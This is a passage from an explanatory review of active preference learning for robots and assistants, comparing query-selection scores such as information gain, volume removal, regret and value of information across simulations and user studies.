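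Both are instances of a general recipe in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025). A forecaster gives a probability for each possible answer and receives a penalty that depends on the actual answer. The penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule if the forecaster can minimise the expected penalty only by giving their true probabilities. A forecaster who knows the person's weights has a lower expected penalty than one who knows only the belief. The difference measures how much knowing the weights helps predict the answer.

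If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer, the difference is information gain. If the penalty is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the actual answer, the first forecaster's expected penalty is exactly the volume removal score, and the difference is the variance. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) and *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) both derive the variance result for classifiers.

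Another common score measures disagreement between predicted choices. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) train several neural networks to predict rewards. If a share p of the networks rate the first option strictly higher, the score is p(1 − p), so identical clips score zero. The score doesn't depend on the size of the predicted differences, so a query for which networks predict +0.2 and −0.2 scores as highly as one for which they predict +3 and −3. In their tests, this score still outperformed the alternatives, including information gain.

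### When the two scores agree

If the robot assumes that people always pick the better option, the average user's uncertainty is zero for any query whose options differ in reward. Information gain is then just the entropy of the predicted answer. For a two-way query with a predicted probability p of choosing the first option,

IG(Q) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Like the volume removal score, 2p(1 − p), this information gain is highest at p = ½ and falls steadily on either side, so the two scores rank all such queries identically. The question about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second now scores a full bit. Exact duplicates still score zero if the choice model splits ties at random, but near-duplicates are no longer penalised.

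With three options, volume removal and information gain can rank queries differently even without noise. A query with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a volume removal of 0.50 and an information gain of 1 bit. A query with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a lower volume removal, 0.465, but a higher information gain, 1.18 bits.

Information gain can identify hard queries only if the choice model makes mistakes more likely when the options are closer in reward. If every user makes a mistake 10% of the time, however similar the options are, the robot subtracts the same 0.47 bits from every query's score. The ranking of two-way queries then depends only on how even the predicted split is, as it does without noise, so the scores still rank these queries the same way. Maximum entropy sampling was designed for problems with such constant noise, where leaving out the second term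 does not change which query it picks.

The rationality coefficient β sets how quickly mistakes become more likely, so a robot that assumes the wrong value can start choosing hard questions again. At β = 1, the query with a difference of 0.2 scores 0.007 bits. A robot that assumes β = 10 scores it at 0.47 bits, and one that assumes β = 50 scores it at more than 0.99, even though the person's answers are no more reliable. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate model of the person. Bıyık's dissertation offers a partial remedy, in which the robot learns β or the smallest noticeable difference δ along with the weights, but still chooses queries for what they reveal about the weights.

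## Do people find information-gain queries easier, and does the robot learn faster?

In experiments that Bıyık and colleagues published in 2019, robots learned simulated users' weights faster with information gain than with volume removal, and real people rated the information-gain questions as easier to answer. However, the simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones. Much of the advantage therefore reflects how hard the volume-removal questions were.

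### The simulations

The researchers simulated four systems: an abstract linear system with six state variables and three controls, a car driving near another car, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) that reaches for a target near an obstacle. The last three had four features each. The tosser's were how far and how high the object flew, how often it flipped, and how close it landed to a basket.

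For each system, the researchers drew 100 sets of true weights at random and had simulated users answer two-way comparisons. The robot chose from 500,000 comparisons between randomly generated motions. The researchers measured success by alignment, the cosine measure from Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 simulations.

Average alignment rose faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four systems, with or without an "About Equal" option. Volume removal improved with that option, but not enough to close the gap. Learning was also faster with information gain when the program computed motions from scratch for every system except the Fetch robot, so the limited pool of motions did not explain the result.

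The researchers also counted wrong answers, meaning choices of the option with the lower true reward. Information gain led to significantly fewer of them than volume removal, especially in the first few questions. But in the 2019 paper they add that information gain was only "slightly better than uniformly random querying". Volume removal therefore produced harder questions than random selection did. In the 2020 journal version, Bıyık and colleagues repeat the comparison with volume removal but omit the remark about random questions.

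*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a geometric point that may explain why the benefit came early. To learn something new, the robot asks the person to compare motions that have about equal reward under its current estimate of the weights. Once that estimate is nearly right, the person also finds the motions about equal, so the questions become harder to answer. Random questions don't become harder in this way. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and the two motions' features differ by a vector of length 4. If the estimate is 60 degrees off, the reward difference can be as large as 3.5, and the person may answer wrongly only 3% of the time. If it is 10 degrees off, the difference is at most 0.7, and the person answers wrongly at least a third of the time.

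The "About Equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers. To find out whether it helped only by preventing mistakes, the researchers reran the simulations and discarded every "About Equal" answer. Learning slowed for the car, the tosser and the Fetch robot, so the robot was also learning from the "About Equal" answers themselves. The effect was very small in the linear system.

All these simulations favour information gain because the simulated users answered according to the robot's own choice model, and their rewards were exactly weighted sums of the features the robot knew. A score that uses a choice model to avoid mistaken answers should do well with users who follow that model. Only tests with people can show whether they find information-gain queries easier, as predicted.

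### The user studies

Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and tosser, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. They first ranked the features, described in plain language, to help them stay consistent. Each person then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. The questions had no "About Equal" option.

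After each question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. The average rating was higher for information gain in all three tasks (p < 0.005). If the methods were equally easy, a gap this large would appear less than once in 200 studies. Participants also said whether they could tell the two options apart. They could not for several of the pairs produced by volume removal, but information gain largely avoided this problem. The difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tosser (p < 0.005), but the paper reports no significant difference for the Fetch robot.

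At the end of the car and tosser tasks, participants compared two motions, each optimised for the weights learned with one of the methods. They significantly preferred the motion from information gain (p < 0.05). This is the paper's best evidence that the robot learned something useful, because people judged its behaviour rather than its weights. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch robot because computing its best motion would have taken too long.

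The samples were small, and the journal version reports the same two groups of participants, so it does not replicate the result. The test on the ease ratings treated the two sets of ratings as independent, although the same people gave both. Most importantly, nobody in the study answered random questions, so the ratings show only that information-gain questions were easier than volume-removal questions, which had done worse than random ones in the simulations.

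*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), whose authors overlap with the 2019 team, does compare information gain with random questions. People rated the motions that a robot had learned from their answers. Information gain got better ratings, but only at the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05). From a curve fitted to the ratings, the researchers estimated that information gain was 1.95 times as likely as random questioning to get the better rating.

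### What other teams found

Two later studies by other teams suggest that the ease of a question depends on more than the score used to choose it. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to rate the same statement about ease. Two of the methods they compared selected questions by information gain, but from different candidates. One chose among random motions in randomly varied surroundings and received a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. The other, CRED, received a median of 6. It computed the best motion for each of several plausible sets of weights, then searched for surroundings that would set those motions apart. The learned rewards also correlated better with the true ones under CRED, with medians of 0.78 against 0.57 in a navigation task and 0.97 against 0.75 in a tabletop task, though the tabletop difference was not significant. Bıyık and colleagues also used a pool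 of random motions, so better candidates might have made their questions easier too. There is also evidence that a score based on regret, the utility lost by acting on the wrong weights, gives easier questions still.

Dennler and colleagues compared information gain with CMA-ES, an optimisation method that samples motions around a current best guess and moves that guess towards the motions people rank highly. Their own method, CMA-ES-IG, also groups the samples into clusters and shows the motion at the centre of each, so that people can see the differences. In one set of simulations, 100 simulated users ranked four options at a time for 30 rounds. The researchers measured alignment and also regret, which depends on the chosen behaviour. The figures below are averages over the 30 rounds.

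| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Regret, information gain | Regret, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 2.12 | 1.45 |

Dennler and colleagues found that information gain was significantly better with 4 or 8 features and significantly worse with 16 or 32. The 2019 simulations had four to six features, which is in the range where it does well. However, Dennler and colleagues' formula predicts the person's answer from the single most probable weight vector instead of averaging over the belief, so their results apply to a variant of the information-gain score.

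In this experiment, alignment and regret favoured the same method, but they can disagree. Suppose a user's weights on speed and on lifts are equally large. A robot that has learned whether the user likes speed, but not whether they like lifts, has an alignment of 0.5, and so does one that has learned only whether they like lifts. In a building without lifts, only the first robot can choose the behaviour the user prefers. The learning curves from 2019 show only alignment, so the two robots would look the same on them.

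Dennler and colleagues also had 14 people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to make expressive gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, people rated ease of use at an average of 5.13 for information gain, 4.87 for plain CMA-ES and 5.50 for CMA-ES-IG. The difference between information gain and CMA-ES-IG was not significant. But when people ranked the three methods overall, information gain came last. The researchers say this is because its suggestions never visibly improve. Even as the robot's estimate gets better, it keeps showing mediocre motions because those are the ones it is unsure about. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in the journal version, citing research showing that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't learned something when it has.

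### Starting with a demonstration

The main addition in the journal version is DemPref, in which the person first demonstrates the task and the robot then asks comparison questions. The robot's starting belief gives more probability to weights that assign the demonstrated motion a high reward. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions achieved the same alignment as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration, depending on the task. But on the Fetch robot, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, because the three concentrated its belief on the wrong weights. These simulations selected questions by volume removal, so they do not measure the benefit of information gain.

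Bıyık and colleagues also argue that a demonstration should come before the questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. With a single question, the robot must learn at least as much from the best question given the demonstration as from one chosen without it. For a longer series, the proof also requires greedy selection to do at least as well as the questions chosen without the demonstration, which is not guaranteed. In simulations with information gain and 15 questions, alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, though the differences were small. The demonstration in these tests was the best motion in the pool, which a real person could rarely provide.

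In a study with 15 people, which also used volume removal, a robot learned either from one demonstration and 15 comparisons or from five demonstrations alone. People significantly preferred the version with comparisons and said the resulting robot did the task better, but they did not find that version significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question, and one found the questions hard to understand.

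In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) dispute the general rule that demonstrations should come first. They consider a robot that can choose which kind of feedback to request, and find that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people act very unreliably. This is compatible with the argument about order, which assumes that the robot will get the demonstration anyway, but it means that a robot should not request one by default from someone who struggles with the controls.

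### When the robot misjudges the person

Overestimating the rationality coefficient β makes hard questions look more informative than they are, so the robot can learn much less than it expects. Suppose the person's β is 1, but the robot assumes it is 10. Half of users think the first motion is better by 0.3, and half think it is worse by 0.3. The robot predicts that people will pick the motion they prefer 95% of the time, so it expects the answer to provide 0.72 bits. In fact, they pick it only 57% of the time, and the answer provides 0.016 bits.

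This error matters when the robot has to choose between a question whose two motions differ only slightly and one that splits users unevenly. In the uneven question, for example, one user in ten might prefer the first motion by 3 while everyone else prefers the second by 3.

| Question | Score if the robot assumes β = 10 | True value if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, difference of 0.3 | 0.72 bits | 0.016 bits |
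| One in ten prefers the first, difference of 3 | 0.47 bits | 0.30 bits |

The robot asks the first question and learns roughly a twentieth of what it could have learned from the second. It also updates too strongly on the answer, raising its confidence in one kind of user from 50% to 95% when 57% would be correct. If it asks again and gets the same answer, its confidence reaches 99.8%. But 18% of users give the wrong answer both times, which leaves the robot almost certain of the wrong weights.

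The opposite error does less damage. If the person's β is 10 and the robot assumes 1, it asks the second question and gains 0.47 bits instead of a possible 0.72. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where overestimating β harmed learning much more than underestimating it. Their proofs help explain why. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their answers, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example above, a wrong answer has a probability of 0.43 at β = 1 but only 0.05 at β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

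### Learning how reliable the person is

An obvious remedy is to estimate β from data. Ghosal and colleagues do this with a calibration phase, in which people give feedback according to a reward function the researchers specified. Because the reward is known, the researchers can estimate β from people's mistakes. In a study with seven people, the robot learned better with a fitted β than with the default value of 1 when people gave demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult. The fitted β did no worse for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

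*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that β cannot be identified without a known reward, because raising β has the same effect as scaling up the reward weights. This makes calibration hard to avoid, but it is unclear whether people can answer convincingly according to preferences they don't have. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and leave other ways of fitting β to future work.

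Bıyık and colleagues proposed that the robot learn such numbers along with the weights, but they tested this only for δ, the smallest noticeable difference. In simulations of 100 users with δ values between 0 and 2, the robot learned more slowly than when it knew δ, but still faster than when users had to pick one of the two motions. An "About Equal" option therefore helps even if the robot doesn't know how readily a person will use it.

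Evidence from real people supports offering such an option. In an experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), people judged which of two robot behaviours was closer to a target. When the behaviours were very similar, they said they couldn't tell about 60% of the pairs apart. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. A forced comparison would therefore have recorded many guesses as preferences.

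With a single β, the model also treats a person as equally reliable on every question with the same difference in reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for comparisons of language-model outputs wherever cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgement. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β on each question, to represent how much attention the person pays to that feature.

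Merker and colleagues start from the observation that people who demonstrate a task attend to some features and neglect others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but forget about its distance from people. The robot works out which features the person neglected and corrects its starting belief by discarding what the demonstrations suggested about them. It then tells the person to focus on those features when comparing motions, and sets β to zero for all the others. A question whose options differ only in the other features now has an information gain of zero, so the robot won't ask it. In simulations, correcting the starting belief improved on standard information gain by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the correction and the instruction each significantly improved the learned reward. The method depends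 on people following the instruction. If one of the other features, such as speed, still influences their choice, the robot will attribute its effect to a feature they were told to focus on.

### When a large difference is hard to judge

Under the softmax model, a question is hard only if the options are nearly equal in reward. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider a different kind of difficulty. Their assistant proposes changes to a piece of work, such as code or a design, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A sweeping change may be an improvement, but checking it takes so much effort that the user rejects it anyway. Their model gives the probability of acceptance as

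P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·[ΔV − ρ·g(d)]))

ΔV is how much better the user would find the proposed version, d is its distance from the current one, and g is a function that converts distance into evaluation burden. The number ρ sets how much that burden matters to this user, and κ serves as the rationality coefficient.

In one illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the value gained equals the distance, and the burden is the square of the distance. A proposal at distance 3 would improve the work by 3 units, but the burden of 9, weighted by ρ, subtracts 4.5, so the user accepts it only 18% of the time. An assistant that ignored the burden would expect acceptance 95% of the time, and would wrongly take a rejection as strong evidence that the user disliked the change.

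An assistant that does model the burden can learn from rejections. Zhu and colleagues prove that the user's answer is most informative about ρ at a distance where the user is more likely to reject the proposal than accept it. In the illustration, acceptance and rejection are equally likely at distance 2, but the most informative distance is about 3. An assistant that only makes proposals it expects the user to accept will therefore be slow to learn how large a change the user can evaluate.

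They tested an assistant that plans two proposals ahead, accounting for what it would learn from each response. In a simulated task with a high penalty for evaluation, it reached the user's preferred goal in 52% of runs. An assistant that learned the same things about the user but considered only the next proposal succeeded in 22%, and one that ignored the penalty and always proposed the most valuable option never succeeded. When the penalty was lower, planning ahead brought no benefit. All the users were simulated and followed the assistant's own response model, as in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

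## When does knowing more about the reward fail to improve the choice?

In the running example, a robot that chooses queries by information gain asks about lifts and ramps before speed. L provides 1 bit but is worth nothing, because the building has no lift or ramp, while S provides 0.72 bits and is worth 0.8. The answers to both queries are noise-free, so human error plays no part in this.

Information gain can misrank queries for two reasons. First, many different reward weights can make the same behaviour best, so an answer may distinguish between users whom the robot would serve in the same way. Second, information gain depends only on probabilities, so a query that settles something very important to the user may score no higher than one that settles something the user hardly cares about.

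### Many reward weights can share one best behaviour

S removes 0.72 of the robot's initial 1.72 bits of uncertainty about the user, and afterwards the robot always picks the motion its user prefers. The remaining bit concerns lifts and ramps, and removing it would not improve the robot's choice. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) defines the value of perfect information as the expected improvement in a decision from resolving all the uncertainty behind it. In the example this value is 0.8, and S alone provides all of it.

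A query can also be irrelevant to the decision when every feature matters. Suppose a user's weights on speed and on clearance from obstacles are cos θ and sin θ, and the robot considers every angle θ from 0° to 60° equally likely. It can choose a fast motion, worth cos θ, or a wide one, worth sin θ. Users with θ below 45° prefer the fast motion, which is also the robot's best choice if it asks nothing. Before acting, the robot can ask the user one question, which the user answers without error, by showing two clips that trade speed against clearance at a suitable rate and asking which is better.

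| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Is θ above 30°? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is θ above 45°? | 0.81 bits | 0.046 |

The question about 30° divides users evenly. If θ is below 30°, the fast motion is best. If θ is between 30° and 60°, the two motions are equally good on average, so the robot loses nothing by moving fast after either answer. The question about 45° divides users less evenly but identifies exactly those who want the wide motion.

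Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show the same effect in a driving simulation. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with the weights of a simulated user. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the range, but the errors in the best driving paths for those weights fell into a few clusters, because many different vectors led to nearly the same path.

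### Bits take no account of the stakes

Like its value, the information gain of S depends on p, the probability that the user likes speed, but the two peak in different places:

| Probability that the user likes speed | Information gain of S (bits) | Value of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Information gain is highest when the two kinds of user are equally common, while the value of information is highest when the two actions have equal expected utility. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.86, the query provides less information but becomes more valuable.

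Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that information gain can rank two options arbitrarily badly for this reason. The paper is about programs that decide which calculation to run before they return an answer, but the same mathematics applies to preferences. The proof can be translated into an example about a robot that serves drinks. Half of users prefer a blue cup and half a red one, and the right cup adds 0.01 to the reward. One user in ten wants no milk, and getting the milk wrong reduces the reward by 1.

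If the robot asks about the cup, it gains 1 bit and its chance of choosing the right cup rises from a half to certainty, which is worth 0.005. If it asks about milk, it gains only 0.47 bits but avoids a loss of 1 for a tenth of users, which is worth 0.1. Information gain therefore selects the cup question, which has a twentieth of the milk question's value. If the cup mattered even less, that fraction would fall towards zero, but the number of bits would stay the same. Both questions are relevant to the decision, since both answers affect what the robot serves.

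The proof assumes error-free answers, and the example is weaker under the softmax model. With β = 1, people who care so little about the cup would answer almost at random, so the information gain of the cup question would be close to zero. Information gain can therefore reflect the stakes indirectly, because answers are less reliable when less is at stake.

Information gain increases with the stakes only up to a point. Suppose the robot must choose between two motions, and two equally common kinds of user disagree about which is better. If each user's preferred motion is better by 3, asking provides 0.72 bits and is worth 1.4. If it is better by 60, asking is worth 30, but the information gain still cannot exceed 1 bit. The reliability of an answer also depends on how much the clips in the query differ, and they may differ much more than the actions the robot will later choose from. For example,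 clips of exaggerated motions can produce reliable answers about a feature that hardly varies in normal use.

### The task for which information gain is the right score

Information gain equals value of information for one particular task, in which the robot never moves and only reports a probability for each kind of user. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's actual kind. The score is 0 if the robot was certain and right, −1 if it gave the right kind a probability of one half, and −2 if it gave a probability of one quarter.

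The robot maximises its expected payment by reporting exactly what it believes. The best it can expect is therefore the sum of each probability times its own logarithm, which is the entropy with its sign reversed: V(b) = −H(w). Substituting this into the definition of value of information gives

VOI(Q) = Σᵣ pᵣ·[−H(w | r)] − [−H(w)] = H(w) − Σᵣ pᵣ·H(w | r) = IG(Q)

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used this connection to show that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, credits the example to Bernardo and, before that, to a 1969 work by Good. He also gives the corresponding results for other tasks. For instance, if the robot has to name the user's kind and earns 1 for a correct guess, V(b) is the highest probability in the belief. The ranking of S and L depends on the task:

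| What the robot has to do | Value of S | Value of L |
|---|---|---|
| Report probabilities, with logarithmic payment | 0.72 | 1 |
| Name the kind of user, earning 1 if right | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Move fast or carefully | 0.8 | 0 |

DeGroot concludes that measures of uncertainty and measures of utility are less distinct than they seem. Each reasonable measure of uncertainty corresponds to some decision problem, a correspondence he had studied in 1962 for unknowns with finitely many possible values. A designer who chooses entropy to stay neutral about the robot's task has therefore still chosen a task, one that few robots perform. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (2022) instead defines the entropy of a belief as the expected loss of the best action in the robot's task, so the expected fall in entropy is the value of the answer for that task.

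Bernardo defends information gain on the grounds that scientists usually cannot say in advance how useful their results will be. The same can be true for a robot whose future tasks are unknown. L would have some value if the robot might later move to a building with both a lift and a ramp. The argument is weaker when the designer already knows which actions the robot will choose between.

### How much a given amount of information can be worth

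Although information gain does not determine value, it does limit it. Let R be the range of utilities, meaning the highest utility that any action has for any user minus the lowest. Tuisov proves a result that, in these terms, becomes

VOI(Q) ≤ R · √(IG(Q) / 2)

with information gain measured in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The proof has three steps:

1. The total variation distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of reward weights. If an answer moves the belief by a distance t, the expected utility of any one action changes by at most R · t. The expected utility of the best action therefore also changes by at most R · t.
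2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that t is at most √(D/2). Here D is the relative entropy, the average logarithm of the factor by which the answer changes each weight vector's probability, with the average taken over the new belief.
3. The average of D over all possible answers is the information gain. The average of a set of square roots never exceeds the square root of their average, so the average distance is at most √(IG/2).

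For S, utilities run from −6 to 1, so R is 7. The information gain is 0.50 nats, which gives a ceiling of 7 × √0.25 = 3.5, more than four times the true value of 0.8. Each step of the proof contributes to the gap. An answer to S moves the belief by an average distance of 0.32, which allows a value of up to 2.2. Pinsker's inequality raises this limit to 3.1, and averaging inside the square root raises it to 3.5. The ceiling for L is 4.1, higher than for S, although L has no value.

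The volume removal score of S is also 0.32. When answers are noise-free, volume removal equals the average distance that an answer moves the belief, so R times volume removal is a tighter ceiling than the one from information gain. With noisy answers, the volume removal ceiling still holds but can be useless. For the identical clips of T, it is 3.5, whereas the information gain ceiling is correctly zero.

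The bound is most useful for discarding queries. The hard query from earlier, where users see a difference of only 0.2, provides 0.007 bits, so its answer can be worth at most 5% of the utility range. But the bound falls slowly, dropping to a tenth only when the information drops to a hundredth. It is also high when a single kind of user has an extreme dislike, because that makes R large. There is no corresponding lower bound, since L provides a full bit and has no value.

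### Choosing queries by regret

Wilde and colleagues' remedy is to choose queries by regret, which measures how much worse a path is for a user than that user's own best path. They describe preferences by costs instead of rewards, so the best path is the cheapest. Let P be the best path for weights w_P, let Q be the best path for weights w_Q, and let c(P, w_Q) be the cost of P to a user with weights w_Q. The regret of P for that user is the ratio c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q). A ratio of 1.5 means that P costs the user 50% more than necessary. With b for the belief, the score of the pair is

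b(w_P) · b(w_Q) · [c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q) + c(Q, w_P) / c(P, w_P)]

It is high when two probable kinds of user would each suffer from the other's best path. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot samples a set of weight vectors and computes the best path for each.
2. It finds the pair of weight vectors with the highest score and asks the user to choose between their two paths.
3. It updates its belief on the assumption that the user picks the cheaper path 85% of the time, however similar the paths are, and returns to step 2.
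4. After the last answer, it averages the weights over the belief and follows the best path for that average.

This procedure would never select query L in the running example, because it compares only behaviours that are best for some user among those available, and no available behaviour involves a lift. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) pursue a similar goal with scores that target behaviour or rankings instead of all the weights.

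The regret score is still a proxy. As *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* points out, it does not look one step ahead by summing over the possible answers, so it ignores what the robot would do after each one. Ratios also change if the designer adds the same constant to the value of every path, even though this leaves all decisions unchanged. They are undefined when a user's best option is worth exactly 0, as careful movement is for users who dislike speed.

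The cost formula can even select a trivial query, in which the two paths are identical. Both ratios are then 1, so they add up to 2 instead of 0. Suppose the belief gives one weight vector a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Pairing the first vector with itself scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. A real comparison scores 0.09 times the sum of its two ratios, so it wins only if that sum exceeds 18. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would remove the problem. Wilde and colleagues define regret as 1 minus the ratio in their driving tests, where paths have rewards instead of costs, so identical paths score zero.

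### How regret compared with information gain

Wilde and colleagues compared their score with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain, which they call "Entropy", in three simulated tasks:

- **Driver** is the car simulation from the 2019 experiments, with four features.
- **Extended Driver** adds further features, such as lateral movement, acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car.
- **Mobile** is a robot that travels through a space with 18 areas where the user would like to see more or less robot traffic. It has 19 features, one for each area and one for travel time.

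Each experiment consisted of 200 runs of 10 queries each. The researchers recorded weight error and path error. Weight error is alignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 0 best. Path error is the relative difference between the learned path and the user's best path, according to the user's true weights, so a path error of 0.05 means that the learned path is 5% worse.

| Task | Path error with information gain | Path error with regret | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, regret |
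|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | about equal overall | about equal overall | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Extended Driver | median about 0.05 after 10 queries | mean and median close to 0 after 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mobile | mean about 0.15 after 8 queries | mean about 0.05 after 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On Driver, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but this did not produce better driving. Regret had the lower path error from the second query to the eighth, and information gain had a slightly lower error in the last two.

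On Extended Driver, neither method reduced the weight error much. Information gain began with the lower path error but hardly improved after the sixth query, and its final error was as high as 0.2 in the worst quarter of runs. With regret, three quarters of runs had almost converged by the eighth query. The contrast was greatest on Mobile, where the two methods had equally poor weight errors. Regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five queries, and a few bad runs account for the remaining average error.

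The last two columns of the table show the average probability that the simulated user picked the truly better path. Regret has no term for human uncertainty, yet its questions were easier to answer than those of information gain on both driving tasks. Wilde and colleagues explain that two paths with high regret must differ greatly in cost. This holds for the two sampled kinds of user, but someone with intermediate preferences might still find the paths about equal.

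Differences in the candidate queries could have explained these results, since the earlier evidence from *CRED* showed that the candidates matter a lot. In the driving tasks, information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths, while regret chose from 40,000 pairs of best paths. But the researchers report that information gain did no better in those tasks when it also used best paths. On Mobile, random paths worked very badly for information gain, so the researchers gave both methods the same set of best paths.

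All the users were simulated, and the researchers leave a user study to future work. The weights were random, so some users wanted the car to leave the road. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, by another team, reports that maximum regret performed worse than Wilde and colleagues had found, and suggests differences in the reward model, the environment or the scoring rule as likely reasons.

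### Does a good path in one scenario predict good behaviour in another?

A robot that learns the best path for its training scenario could still fail in others. Accurate weights should be safer because they apply to every scenario. Wilde and colleagues tested this by drawing 40 random sets of user weights and 200 estimates of each set. They measured each estimate's error in one Driver scenario, then its path error in five others where the second car started from a different position.

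Path error in the training scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. Squared, these correlations mean that training path error accounts for about 85% of the variation in later performance and weight error for about 8%. On Extended Driver the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. Nearly perfect weights did give perfect paths everywhere, but the robot rarely learns weights that accurate from a handful of queries. This weakens the case for information gain that rests on Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 learning curves, which show only alignment.

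On Mobile, neither error predicted performance between new start and goal positions. Each feature there describes one area of the building, and a robot planning a single route has no reason to learn about areas that route never approaches. A query about such an area does not help the robot choose that route but may be important for the next one. A robot that will make many journeys therefore needs a score that averages over them, whether the score is based on regret or value of information.

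### Value of information against mutual information in recommender systems

Wilde and colleagues compared two proxies, so their results do not show how value of information itself performs. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested it in a simulated recommender system with 25,000 users and 10,000 items, where the decision is which items to recommend. The system could show a user five items and ask which was best, ask whether the user wanted something with more or less of an attribute than those items, or combine the two questions.

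The researchers compared value of information with mutual information and the entropy of the predicted answer. They ran 20 queries with each of 16 simulated users and repeated this five times. For each query, the system scored 100 random candidates and asked the highest-scoring one. Mutual information measured how much the answer would reveal about the user's ideal item, which matches the direction of the user's preferences but need not be in the catalogue.

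Value of information led to the best recommendations at every stage of the interaction. The researchers attribute this to choosing queries directly for their ability to improve recommendations. This fits the examples above. Information about an ideal item helps only if it changes which real item the system recommends, and even a large catalogue may contain nothing close to that ideal.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper plots the gap but does not state its size. It also reports that, from the second experiment on, the researchers gave equal weight to a query's information score and to the quality of the items it displays. Value of information and item quality are both in units of utility, but mutual information is in units of information, so the balance between mutual information and item quality depends on how the designer scales utility. The paper also describes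 the mutual information method as choosing the query that minimises mutual information. This is probably a slip, but a program that followed it literally would have asked the least informative questions.

This simulation, like the robotics ones, used artificial users who answered according to the system's own choice model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that value of information also outperformed information gain in tests of language-model assistants with simulated users.

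## Can the information score be aimed at the decision?

Information gain favours the question about lifts and ramps because it counts everything an answer reveals about the user. Targeted information gain counts only what the answer reveals about a quantity that matters for the decision. If Z is that quantity, the score is the expected fall in its entropy:

IG_Z(Q) = H(Z) − Σᵣ pᵣ·H(Z | r)

The simplest way to aim the score at the decision is to measure information about which action is best. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) does this in medicine, where a program chooses which earlier patient to follow up before it recommends a treatment for a new one. In the running example, moving fast is best for 80% of users and moving carefully for the other 20%, so the robot starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the best action. S removes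 all of it and scores 0.72 bits. L scores 0 because the split stays at 80:20 whatever the user answers.

The score is no harder to write down than ordinary information gain, because the same rearrangement works:

IG_Z(Q) = H(r) − E[H(r | Z)]

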